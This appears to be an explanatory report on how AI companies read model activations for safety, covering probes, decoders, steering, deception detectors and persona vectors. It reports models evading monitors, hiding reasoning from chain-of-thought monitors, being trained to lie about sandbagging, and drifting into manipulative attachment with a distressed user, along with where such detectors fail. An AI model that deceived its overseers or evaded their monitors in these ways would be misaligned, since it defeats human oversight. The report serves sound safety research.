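# How AI companies use the monitoring of internal representations as a safety method

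## What it means to read a model's activations and to use the reading

A language model is a program that continues text. As it does so, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, which whoever runs the model can copy as they appear. Activation monitoring means reading these values for a purpose, such as spotting a user who wants help with a cyberattack, noticing that the model is doing something nobody asked for, following a trait such as flattery through training, or examining a model before its release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the Gemini, GPT and Claude models, have all published work on it. It is harder to establish how much they rely on it in their products, partly because the words "monitoring", "interpretability" and "deployment" cover very different activities.

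### From text to activations

Programmers who want to stop a program that another program started often ask, "In Python, how do I kill a child process?" A filter that looks for alarming words would find "kill" and "child" in this question.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of a few thousand numbers for each one. At this stage the list for "kill" is the same as it would be in a murder mystery. The lists then pass through the model's layers, of which a large model has dozens. In each layer an attention step brings information into a token's list from the tokens before it, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) reworks each token's list on its own. Both steps add their result to what was already there. If h is the list, one layer computes

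h′ = h + attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. By the middle layers, the list at "process" includes information from "Python", "kill" and "child", and it should resemble the list for a question about quitting an app far more than the list for a threat. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final token to compute probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the steps.

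A list of numbers is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and the difference between two points is an arrow. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known finding that in older word models, "king" minus "queen" gives nearly the same arrow as "man" minus "woman", so the arrow can stand for gender. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that networks represent concepts as directions.

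A toy case shows why this is convenient. Suppose a list had three numbers instead of thousands, and the direction for violence were (0.6, 0, 0.8). Multiplying a list by this direction entry by entry and adding the results gives a reading of how strongly the list expresses violence. The list (2, 5, 1) gives 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2, while (−1, 5, 0.5) gives −0.2, which is close to zero. The same direction can also be used to change a list. Adding three times the direction to the first list gives (3.8, 5, 3.4), which has a reading of 5.

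Looking at single numbers in the list works poorly because each one usually responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that models represent many more concepts than their lists have entries, so the concepts have to share entries. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis. Directions can overlap slightly and still be told apart, and one list can score high on many of them at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an input showing the Matterhorn would score on "peak", "pyramid" and "tallness" together.

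The hypothesis holds for some concepts and fails for others. Lee and colleagues collect the exceptions. Several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one study found a direction for the link between a country and its capital but not for the link between a company and its chief executive. Sometimes the researcher has picked the wrong concept. Probes used to read the board from a model trained on records of Othello games were 62–75% accurate when they classified stones as "white" or "black", and 99% accurate when they classified them as "mine" or "yours". Researchers therefore can't assume that a direction for a concept such as "planning a cyberattack" exists at a given layer of a given model. They have to look for it and test it, and test again when a company replaces its model.

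### Ways of reading, and a way of changing

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a probe trained on labelled examples turns the activations from one layer near the middle of the model into a score, and the system acts if the score passes a threshold. Probes require little extra computation because the model has already computed their input. OpenAI calls its probes "activation classifiers", which *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as detectors that inspect a model's internal activity.

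A *trait direction* is a direction in a model's activations along which a character trait grows stronger. Anthropic's "persona vectors" are one kind. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to compute one, which is to take the average activation when the model shows the trait and subtract the average when it does not.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary of directions. Its training penalises poor reconstruction of the original list and the use of too many features. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels in advance, but a person or another model has to guess what each feature means from the texts that activate it most.

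A *decoder* turns activations into sentences. Anthropic's version, the natural language autoencoder, uses two modified copies of the model under study. One writes a description of a list of activations, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close rebuild. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the rebuilt lists account for 60–80% of the variation in the originals, but that the descriptions get details wrong. For example, the description for a passage about a dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a related tool, a model trained to answer arbitrary questions about activations.

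Decoders can reveal information that a model does not report when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by having Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model guessed better from decoded descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text itself.

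Such a result shows that the information is present in the activations, but testing whether the model's behaviour depends on it requires an intervention. *Steering* means changing activations while the model runs, usually by adding or subtracting a direction, as in the toy case above. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that drops sound advice as soon as a patient objects. Adding a direction for "keeps to its assessment" at every step should make it give way less. Steering can also check a reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded activations from Claude Opus 4.6 partway through a couplet, found "rabbit" as the coming rhyme, edited the description to "mouse" and steered with the difference. The rhyme changed about half the time, which is decent evidence that the decoder had found some, but not all, of what determined the rhyme.

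### Activations, outputs and written reasoning

In most monitoring, a second language model reads the user's request or the reply and judges whether something is wrong. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) treats this method and activation probing as the two common approaches. An earlier comparison, *Activation Monitoring*, found that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers and that the errors of the two were not correlated. The second finding matters more in practice. If the errors are unrelated, a request that gets past the text classifier is no more likely than any other to get past the probe, so running both is worthwhile.

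*Chain-of-thought monitoring* also reads text, although people often describe it as looking inside the model. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the monitor reads that reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why this can work in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. While a model processes a single token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and it can return to the lower layers only through a token the model has written. Sufficiently long reasoning therefore has to pass through the written text at some point, though short reasoning does not. Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought can look harmless while the harmful reasoning takes place in the activations.

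OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors in tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so. These findings make activations more attractive as a second source of evidence, but they don't make activations reliable. Barez and colleagues name three difficulties: choosing what to watch among millions of features, false alarms on legitimate reasoning, and models that learn to hide whatever the monitor looks for. They also cite a study in which automated auditors predicted a model's behaviour no better with tools for reading activations than with transcripts alone.

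Companies mix these methods, and their labels do little to distinguish them. Under the heading "Expanding chain-of-thought monitoring", for example, OpenAI describes a system in which activation classifiers check every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which then examine the model's reasoning and tool use. This is *two-stage screening*, in which a detector that needs little compute checks everything and a slower, more accurate one checks only what the first flags.

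### Misuse and misalignment

*Misuse* is harm that a user seeks with the model's help, such as breaking into a hospital's network. *Misalignment* is behaviour of the model itself that its developer or user did not want. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test when the user asked it to repair the program.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by whether the adversary is the user or the AI system. It defines misalignment narrowly, requiring that the system knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent, though it interprets "knowingly" broadly. A looser definition without this requirement is easier to use for monitoring, because a detector's alarm does not establish whether the model acted knowingly.

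The same kind of detector can be used to detect user misuse or model misbehaviour. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports adding activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse by users, while the two-stage system above looks for unauthorised actions by the model. Good results on one task are weak evidence of how well a detector will do on the other. A company can collect malicious requests and label them by reading them. There are fewer natural examples of serious misalignment, so researchers often have to stage it, and a detector that works on staged cases may have learned to recognise signs of staging rather than misalignment.

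### Five kinds of use and four grades of evidence

Whether companies "use" activation monitoring is five separate questions. The list below and the grades of evidence after it were made for this report and are not an industry standard.

1. Research on open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that define a model) anyone can download. The Qwen3-8B test belongs here. Work of this kind tells us what a method can do and nothing about a company's product.
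2. Research on the company's own model, such as the experiments of Kramár and colleagues with probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash.
3. Assessment before release. Anthropic used its decoder when it audited Claude Opus 4.6, and the decoder brought out unspoken *evaluation awareness*, meaning signs that the model recognised a test as a test without saying so. Developers usually publish such findings in a *system card*, the report on testing, risks and safeguards that accompanies a model.
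4. Live traffic, where a detector runs while the model is at work. Most of this concerns customers' requests. OpenAI's monitoring of training runs in which models use tools fits here better than anywhere else, since an alarm can lead staff to stop the activity.
5. Shaping the model that the company serves, either by steering it in service or by training it on signals from its activations. A detector that blocks a reply does not count, because the model stays as it was.

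The evidence for any of these comes in four grades. In the lowest, a company says that it does something but does not show how well it works. OpenAI's account of its activation classifiers is close to this. It reports that the whole monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, but it gives neither *recall*, the share of bad cases that the system catches, nor the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that it flags.

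A statement that includes its method and numbers is better because readers can look for flaws in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report both for their decoder, including the ways it fails.

The third grade is a check by an outsider with access, and what the outsider can confirm depends heavily on what that access includes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits, with more access and more confidence at each level. At the lowest level, auditors typically work for a few weeks to a few months through the model's ordinary interface. They can read chains of thought and switch safety classifiers on and off, so they could confirm that some classifier blocks a dangerous request, but not that it reads activations. Confirming the second point would take *white-box access*, which is permission to inspect a model's weights or activations as well as its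 outputs.

The strongest confirmation of a finding is an independent reproduction, in which other people repeat the work and get the same result. Outsiders mostly cannot do this for a model whose weights are secret. Anthropic released training code and ready-made decoders for open models, so outsiders can reproduce the method, but a success on Qwen3-8B does not confirm the findings about Claude Opus 4.6.

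The order is a rough one. A careful company paper can be worth more than a hurried outside check.

### Trying the lists on a sentence

Suppose a paper ends by remarking that "this technique can be used to monitor models in deployment". This remark falls below the lowest grade of evidence that anyone monitors live traffic this way. Although "deployment" suggests live traffic, "can be" means only that such monitoring is possible, and the experiments behind the remark may be research on a small open model. The remark also names no company and doesn't specify whether the monitor would look for misuse or misalignment.

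Shah and colleagues write that detection of misuse "can be accomplished" by several means, among them "leveraging the internal activations of the model". This is a list of options, not a report of what the company does with Gemini, even though the paper describes Google DeepMind's own approach.

Nine months later Kramár and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, wrote that their findings had "informed the successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini". This is the company's claim about misuse in live traffic on its own product, but it is still a bare statement. Each claim is graded separately, so the paper's methods and error rates earn the second grade only for its experiments. The word "informed" leaves unclear how closely the deployed probes resemble those in the paper, so readers cannot assume that the paper's error rates apply to Gemini's users.

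## Building and testing a probe

A probe's error rate depends on what its builders counted as a positive case, where they got their training examples, which layer of the model they read, where they set the threshold and what data they tested it on. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) documents all of these choices for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, so it is a convenient example to follow from start to finish.

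### From a definition to a score

Developers must first define what the probe should detect. McKenzie and colleagues chose "high-stakes interactions", meaning conversations which suggest that the model's words or actions could have serious real-world consequences. They include a complaint about dangerous negligence on a construction site, for example, but not an argument about where to have dinner.

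Training a probe also requires labelled examples. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write about 8,000 short texts in four languages and several tones, with high-stakes and low-stakes versions of similar situations. GPT-4o also scored the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded any text that scored from 4 to 7 or whose score was uncertain. They labelled their test data in the same way and checked a sample by hand. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's "high" and "low" labels about 87% of the time and with each other about 78% of the time, so the labels are probably about as good as such a fuzzy concept allows. On one set of prompts written to provoke harmful replies, the reviewers agreed with each other only 58% of the time.

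The next choice is which layer to probe. McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation. For each candidate layer, they trained a probe on four fifths of the examples and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every fifth had been used for testing. They chose layer 31 of 80. There is no general rule for choosing a layer, and a bad choice can make a probe much less accurate. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a lie probe on layer 20 of the same Llama model that, on one dataset, ranked honest answers as more likely to be lies than the actual lies. A probe trained in the same way on the middle layer ranked the lies well.

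At the chosen layer each token has a list of numbers, a, with 8,192 entries in this model. A logistic probe turns the list into a probability:

p = σ(w·a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights as long as a, w·a combines the two lists in the same way as the reading for violence in the earlier toy case, and b is a constant. Logistic regression finds the w and b that make p high on examples with the property and low on examples without it. More exactly, it minimises the average of

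−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for an example with the property and 0 for one without, usually with a penalty on large weights.

A difference-of-means direction, like the trait directions described earlier, needs no such search. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the property, then

d = μ₁ − μ₀, and the score of a new activation is a·d / ‖d‖,

where ‖d‖ is the length of d.

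Suppose activations had only two entries, and the averages were (3, 1) with the property and (1, 1) without it. The difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length gives the direction (1, 0). A new activation (2.4, 0.7) scores 2.4 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 2.4. The two averages score 3 and 1, so with a threshold halfway between them, at 2.0, the probe flags the new activation. The second entry does not affect the score because its average is the same in both groups.

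Logistic regression might still use that second entry. If both entries tend to rise together in long texts, a negative weight on the second would cancel some of the noise in the first. If new data lack this pattern, that weight makes the probe less accurate. There are thousands of entries and often fewer training examples than entries, so many weightings fit the training data perfectly, and a perfect fit doesn't identify the one that tracks the intended property. One remedy researchers have tried, according to Al Zami and colleagues, is to restrict the probe to a difference of means.

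A message has many tokens, but the system needs one score. If the scores of three tokens are 0, 0 and 6, their mean is 2 and their maximum is 6. The mean dilutes one alarming word in a long conversation, while the maximum lets that word decide alone. An attention probe has two lists of weights, q and v, and computes

score = Σₛ αₛ (v·aₛ), where αₛ = exp(q·aₛ) / Σₜ exp(q·aₜ).

In an attention probe, the list v rates each token and q sets how much that rating counts. In McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, attention did slightly better on average than taking the mean, and reading only the last token consistently did badly. They also give an example of attention failing. In a request that mentioned a "jammer", v rated that word as high-stakes, but q gave most of the weight to "research" and "purposes", so the probe rated the request as low-stakes.

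### Threshold, recall and cost

A threshold halfway between the averages gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight. This rarely suits a monitor, since nearly all traffic is harmless. Builders more often run the probe on harmless text and set the threshold so that only 1% of it scores higher. If 1% of the harmless activations in the example above scored more than 2.6, the threshold would move from 2.0 to 2.6, and the probe would no longer flag (2.4, 0.7).

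Many papers report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means negative examples tend to score higher. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can be high even when the detector is useless in practice. The middle-layer probe that Al Zami and colleagues discuss ranked lies well, but it flagged none of them when its threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

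McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe on six datasets that differ from its training texts, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health and conversations in which the model uses tools. The mean AUROC was 0.916. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If one message in a thousand were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes messages in a set of 100,000 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe can't work alone where false alarms affect users, but could be a first filter with a false positive rate of 20–40%. Their test was easier than live traffic in one respect, because they had removed ambiguous cases from the test data as well as the training data.

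The claim that a probe reduces computation by a factor of a million is correct for a narrow comparison. The attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. This comparison leaves out the computation that produces the activations, as well as the second stage, in which a language model checks the cases on which the probe is least certain. McKenzie and colleagues found that the two stages together typically matched the accuracy of the language model alone with a third to a half of the computation. This is a useful saving, but the second stage accounts for almost all of the computation still used.

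Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would be used improved it significantly, and with more examples it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted to do the same job. The researchers did not give their fine-tuned language-model monitors the same extra examples, so it is unclear which kind of monitor gains more from them.

### Asking a question first, and probing SAE features

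In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (April 2025), Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing of OpenAI tried two ways of improving on a plain probe. They used a version of GPT-4o and four tasks: detecting harassment and detecting violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, telling right from wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

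Tillman and Mossing's plain probe read the last token of the passage, at a layer about three quarters of the way through the model. In "prompted probing" they added a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and read the activations at the point where the model was about to answer. The question is meant to make the model gather the relevant information in one place. Prompted probing needed the fewest labelled examples, and it worked well when the probe was trained on English passages and tested on other languages. But it takes extra computation, because the model has to process the passage again with the question attached. Tillman and Mossing also warn that in future systems the question could act as a signal for a model to cover up its own misbehaviour. A plain probe doesn't give the model this signal, because it only reads what the model computes anyway.

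To build the SAE probe, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 512,000 features and took each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage. They then kept the 1,000 features that best separated the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to those. The SAE probe mostly beat the plain probe when training and test data were similar. For harassment, even ten features were competitive once there were enough examples. When trained on English and tested on other languages, SAE probes generalised worse than plain ones.

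Tillman and Mossing's results partly answer an influential negative finding. By their summary, a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind and another by Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes rarely beat the best alternative across many datasets and did worse on unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing got more favourable results on familiar data but confirmed the weakness on unfamiliar data. However, their SAE probe used every token, while their plain probe used only the last one, which was the worst option in McKenzie and colleagues' tests. Taking the maximum or mean of the raw activations did not help, but Tillman and Mossing do not report trying an attention probe, so some of the SAE's advantage may come from using the whole passage. On this evidence, a company that expects unfamiliar traffic has little reason to choose an SAE probe for accuracy.

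Neither study shows that probes generally beat language-model monitors. With enough labelled data, all of Tillman and Mossing's probes could beat asking GPT-4o directly, and by a wide margin on the factual questions. But Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the prompts and did not let GPT-4o reason before it answered. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for content moderation matched or slightly exceeded their best probes on harassment and violence.

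### Surface wording and other shortcuts

The high-stakes probe wrongly flagged a question from someone who had gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery. When McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency", the probe no longer flagged it. The probe could also miss high-stakes text that included jokes or phrases such as "responsible money laundering", or in which a harmful request followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

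The training data partly explain this. The first examples GPT-4o wrote relied on a few telltale words. The researchers changed their procedure and filtered out the worst cases, but a classifier that only counts words could still label 88.9% of the training texts correctly. The probe had learned some of the words, but it had also learned more than word counts, because it did far better than a word-based classifier on the test datasets.

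When a probe relies on a shortcut, the problem is hard to notice while the shortcut works. If every dishonest example in the training data follows an instruction to be dishonest, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction. In new data, the instruction and the dishonesty may not occur together, and the probe then fails or even scores honest responses as more dishonest than dishonest ones. This has been the main problem with deception probes.

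### Apollo's deception probe and its replications

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the best-known probe of this type in 2025. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo built it. They used each of a set of true factual statements twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They then fitted a logistic regression to the activations over the statement, leaving out its last few tokens. The probe's score for a new reply is the average over the reply's tokens, and the threshold is set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

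Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at that threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive replies caught fell to 73.2%. The discrepancy did not affect how the probe ranked replies, so the probe had still detected a real difference between deceptive and honest ones. But a company that relied on the original figure would have expected the probe to miss at most one deceptive reply in 25, when it was missing about one in four.

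Cooney and colleagues then tested the same design more widely. They prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia for various reasons, and the probe generally did better on more capable models. Next they trained two Qwen models to lie without being prompted to, for example by training one version to underperform in maths and deny it. On these models, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.50 is chance. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe's scores still helped distinguish lies from honest answers, but the threshold was no longer well placed.

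Training the model to lie only partly explains the drop in performance, because the Apollo probe also did badly when researchers prompted a model without that training to hide its belief about the user's gender. Another probe, which reads the activations at the model's answer to "did you lie?", did well on the prompted model and got worse only on the trained one.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes rely on shortcuts. They had Llama-3.3-70B play flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters who deny basic facts, and compared the characters' false answers with the normal assistant's true answers. Apollo's probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.862. But the false answers followed different prompts from the true ones, so a probe could separate them just by detecting the prompt. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, AUROC fell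 to 0.438. Another Apollo probe, trained on stories in which a character has a reason to lie, fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819.

Another test checked whether a probe detects truth or obedience to instructions. The model gets the sum 7 + 6 and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The right answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". The first Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.170 on this test, so it usually rated the wrong answer in square brackets as more honest than the right answer in parentheses. Of the other earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested, all but one also did worse than chance, and the exception gave reversed results throughout.

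Such failures can be partly repaired. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts and added questions where the prompt demands a false answer, so that truth no longer correlated with obedience or likelihood. The probe scored 0.976 when both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, and above 0.900 on two other models. Its perfect scores on the tests for shortcuts are weaker evidence, since the researchers had designed its training data to remove those same shortcuts. Other shortcuts probably remain, since the "did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the characters' answers.

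Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, also blames narrow training data. On Google's Gemma 3 models, probes trained on text in varied styles reached average AUROCs of 0.979–0.983 on styles absent from their training data. But more variety does not always help. When Cooney and colleagues tried a more varied set of training instructions for the Apollo probe, its median balanced accuracy across models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which tested probes on ten deception datasets, recommends building separate probes for particular kinds of deception. That seems sensible, but builders would need to know in advance which kinds to expect.

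### Deciding what counts as deception

These error rates also depend on the labels. To label a model's false statement as deceptive, researchers must judge what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples where they can make that judgement with confidence.

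One difficulty in testing a probe for deception is that a model can behave deceptively as a reflex. For example, researchers have trained a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, but the model probably does not aim to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can test this by varying the situation, for instance by making the listener visibly sceptical, and checking whether the model's behaviour adapts.

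Role-play also makes deception hard to label. In one common test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a scene. That may not be deception, since an actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience. The same objection applies to von Klinski and colleagues' flat-earthers. The researchers counted any statement that contradicts the normal assistant's belief as a lie, because users see the same falsehood either way. That is a reasonable target for a safety monitor, but a probe that follows the character's beliefs isn't obviously wrong about deception.

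A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, and a detector that did not flag it was correct.

Researchers could label a reply as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues regard this as sound for current models but incomplete. It labels all unverbalised deception as honest, so a probe that responds only to stated plans would get a perfect score while missing the cases for which a company would most want a probe. *Telling FIBS* (2026) claims that probes catch unverbalised deception and are effective at detecting sabotage. Sabotage may be easier to label than unverbalised deception, since investigators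 can check the model's actions against what it said.

Cooney and colleagues' study was in part a reply to these objections. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly concealing. In their own models, they kept only replies where the written reasoning stated the belief, then checked whether the belief also affected other replies. One model had learned to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine verb forms. The two Qwen models acted on their trained belief about gender in 60% and 78% of such indirect tests. This is better evidence of a belief than a single false statement, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that proving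 a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection, so they can only build test cases whose lies are detectable somehow. Selecting replies by their written reasoning also partly explains why a language model that read this reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.52 for the Apollo probe.

Al Zami and colleagues tried to separate a model's belief from its wording. They used part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers from four open models, in which a model often says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question. Sometimes this is true, and sometimes earlier tests have shown that the model does know. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 on this data without using activations, because nearly all the lies are denials and many of the honest replies are not. So the researchers also ran a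 comparison limited to replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer."

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that probes transfer better between datasets when they use directions derived from a model playing different characters. Al Zami and colleagues built such directions from honest and deceptive characters, but on most models these were no better, or barely better, than random directions at separating lies from identically worded honest denials. They then built a "knowledge direction" by putting the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and taking the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets. This direction separated the lies from the honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. When the thresholds were set to flag 1% of each dataset's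 honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

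## Tracking character traits during training

A deception probe scores one reply at a time. Training can also change a model's general character, for example by making it more likely to flatter users or invent facts, and developers want to notice this before they release the model. They can grade the model's answers to test questions, but this only catches changes that show up in those answers. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published research on tracking such changes in the model's activations. With Anthropic's method, developers choose a trait to track in advance, while with OpenAI's they look for whatever has changed.

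### Computing a persona vector

*Persona vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) automated the procedure, so a developer only has to supply a trait's name and a short description. A language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), with one prompt in each pair written to elicit the trait and the other to elicit its opposite. The model under study then answers the same questions under both prompts.

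Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed this protocol in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using 20 questions and five phrasings of each instruction. A second model scored the answers, and the researchers dropped any that made no sense or did not show the intended trait. In their running example, someone has found a neighbour's wallet full of cash, and the "evil" answer is to keep the money and return the empty wallet.

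The persona vector v is a difference of means, like the directions in the previous section, between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. Each answer is represented by the average of its tokens' activations. According to Lambert, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, the researchers keep the layer at which adding the vector changes behaviour most. Adding the vector also tests whether it influences the trait or is only correlated with it. Adding the vector for evil made the models talk about unethical acts, and adding the one for hallucination made them invent facts.

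Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and ran smaller experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They did not demonstrate the method on Claude, although participants in Anthropic's Fellows program led the work.

### Watching a conversation and measuring a change

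The reading for a trait is the projection of an activation onto the trait's vector, which is the same calculation as the difference-of-means score in the previous section. For example, with the vector (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) has a reading of 2.0 and (3, 2) has a reading of 3.4.

To test such readings in conversation, Chen and colleagues wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. When the reading was high before the model began its answer, the answer tended to show the trait, so a monitor could in principle act before the first word appears. However, these prompts openly asked for or against the trait, so part of the reading may reflect the instruction. The same problem made some deception probes look better than they were.

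Lu and colleagues, whose study Lambert describes, avoided this problem. They computed vectors for more than 275 characters, such as engineer, bard and trickster, and found that the characters differed most in how closely they resembled the model's default assistant. They then had Llama-3.3-70B talk with a simulated user in emotional distress. The reading for "assistant" fell gradually over the conversation, and by the sixteenth turn the model was writing that it wanted to be the user's only connection. Nobody had instructed the model to change character, so this is better evidence that a projection can track gradual drift, although it comes from one illustrative conversation.

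Chen and colleagues used the same projection to measure the effect of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. If ā_before and ā_after are the model's average activations on the same prompts, then

shift = (ā_after − ā_before)·v / ‖v‖.

If the two activations in the example above were these averages, the shift would be 3.4 − 2.0 = 1.4.

Chen and colleagues made various datasets that give a model bad traits, sometimes indirectly. One contained wrong answers to maths questions, and models trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to hallucinate. When training on a narrow fault leads to broad bad behaviour like this, it is called *emergent misalignment*. They report that changes in behaviour after fine-tuning correlated strongly with shifts along the vectors for those traits, whether or not the training was meant to cause the changes.

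The correlation was not guaranteed, because the vectors came from models instructed to show a trait, while the fine-tuned models had acquired it from data. Apollo's deception probe did badly in a similar transfer, from lies that models were prompted to tell to lies they were trained to tell. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear why their vectors carry over to fine-tuned models, but suspect the reason is that a persona persists across many tokens. Their models also displayed the traits openly enough for a judge to grade, so we can't infer from the correlation whether a vector would detect a trait that a model conceals.

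### Scoring training data before use

A developer would rather reject bad data than discover its effects afterwards. Chen and colleagues therefore compare each response in a dataset with what the model would have written anyway:

projection difference = (ā_data − ā_own)·v / ‖v‖.

Here ā_data is the average activation as the model processes the dataset's responses, and ā_own is the average over the model's own responses to the same prompts. If ā_data were (4, 1.5), with a reading of 3.6, and ā_own were (2, 1), with a reading of 2.0, the projection difference would be 1.6. Subtracting makes sense because flattering data will do little to change a model that already flatters just as much. The drawback is that the model has to answer the prompts itself before anyone can score the data.

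Across the experimental datasets, this score predicted fairly well which traits a model would show after training. The researchers then tried it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. They trained models on the highest-scoring samples, the lowest-scoring samples and a random selection. High-scoring samples produced more of the trait than random ones, and low-scoring samples typically produced less.

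The pattern held even after a language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait. This is the most useful result in the paper for a company that already filters its data by reading the text. Anthropic's post about the research, *Persona vectors* (2025), gives examples of samples that the score flagged. Some requests for romantic or sexual roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and samples in which a model answered an underspecified question promoted hallucination.

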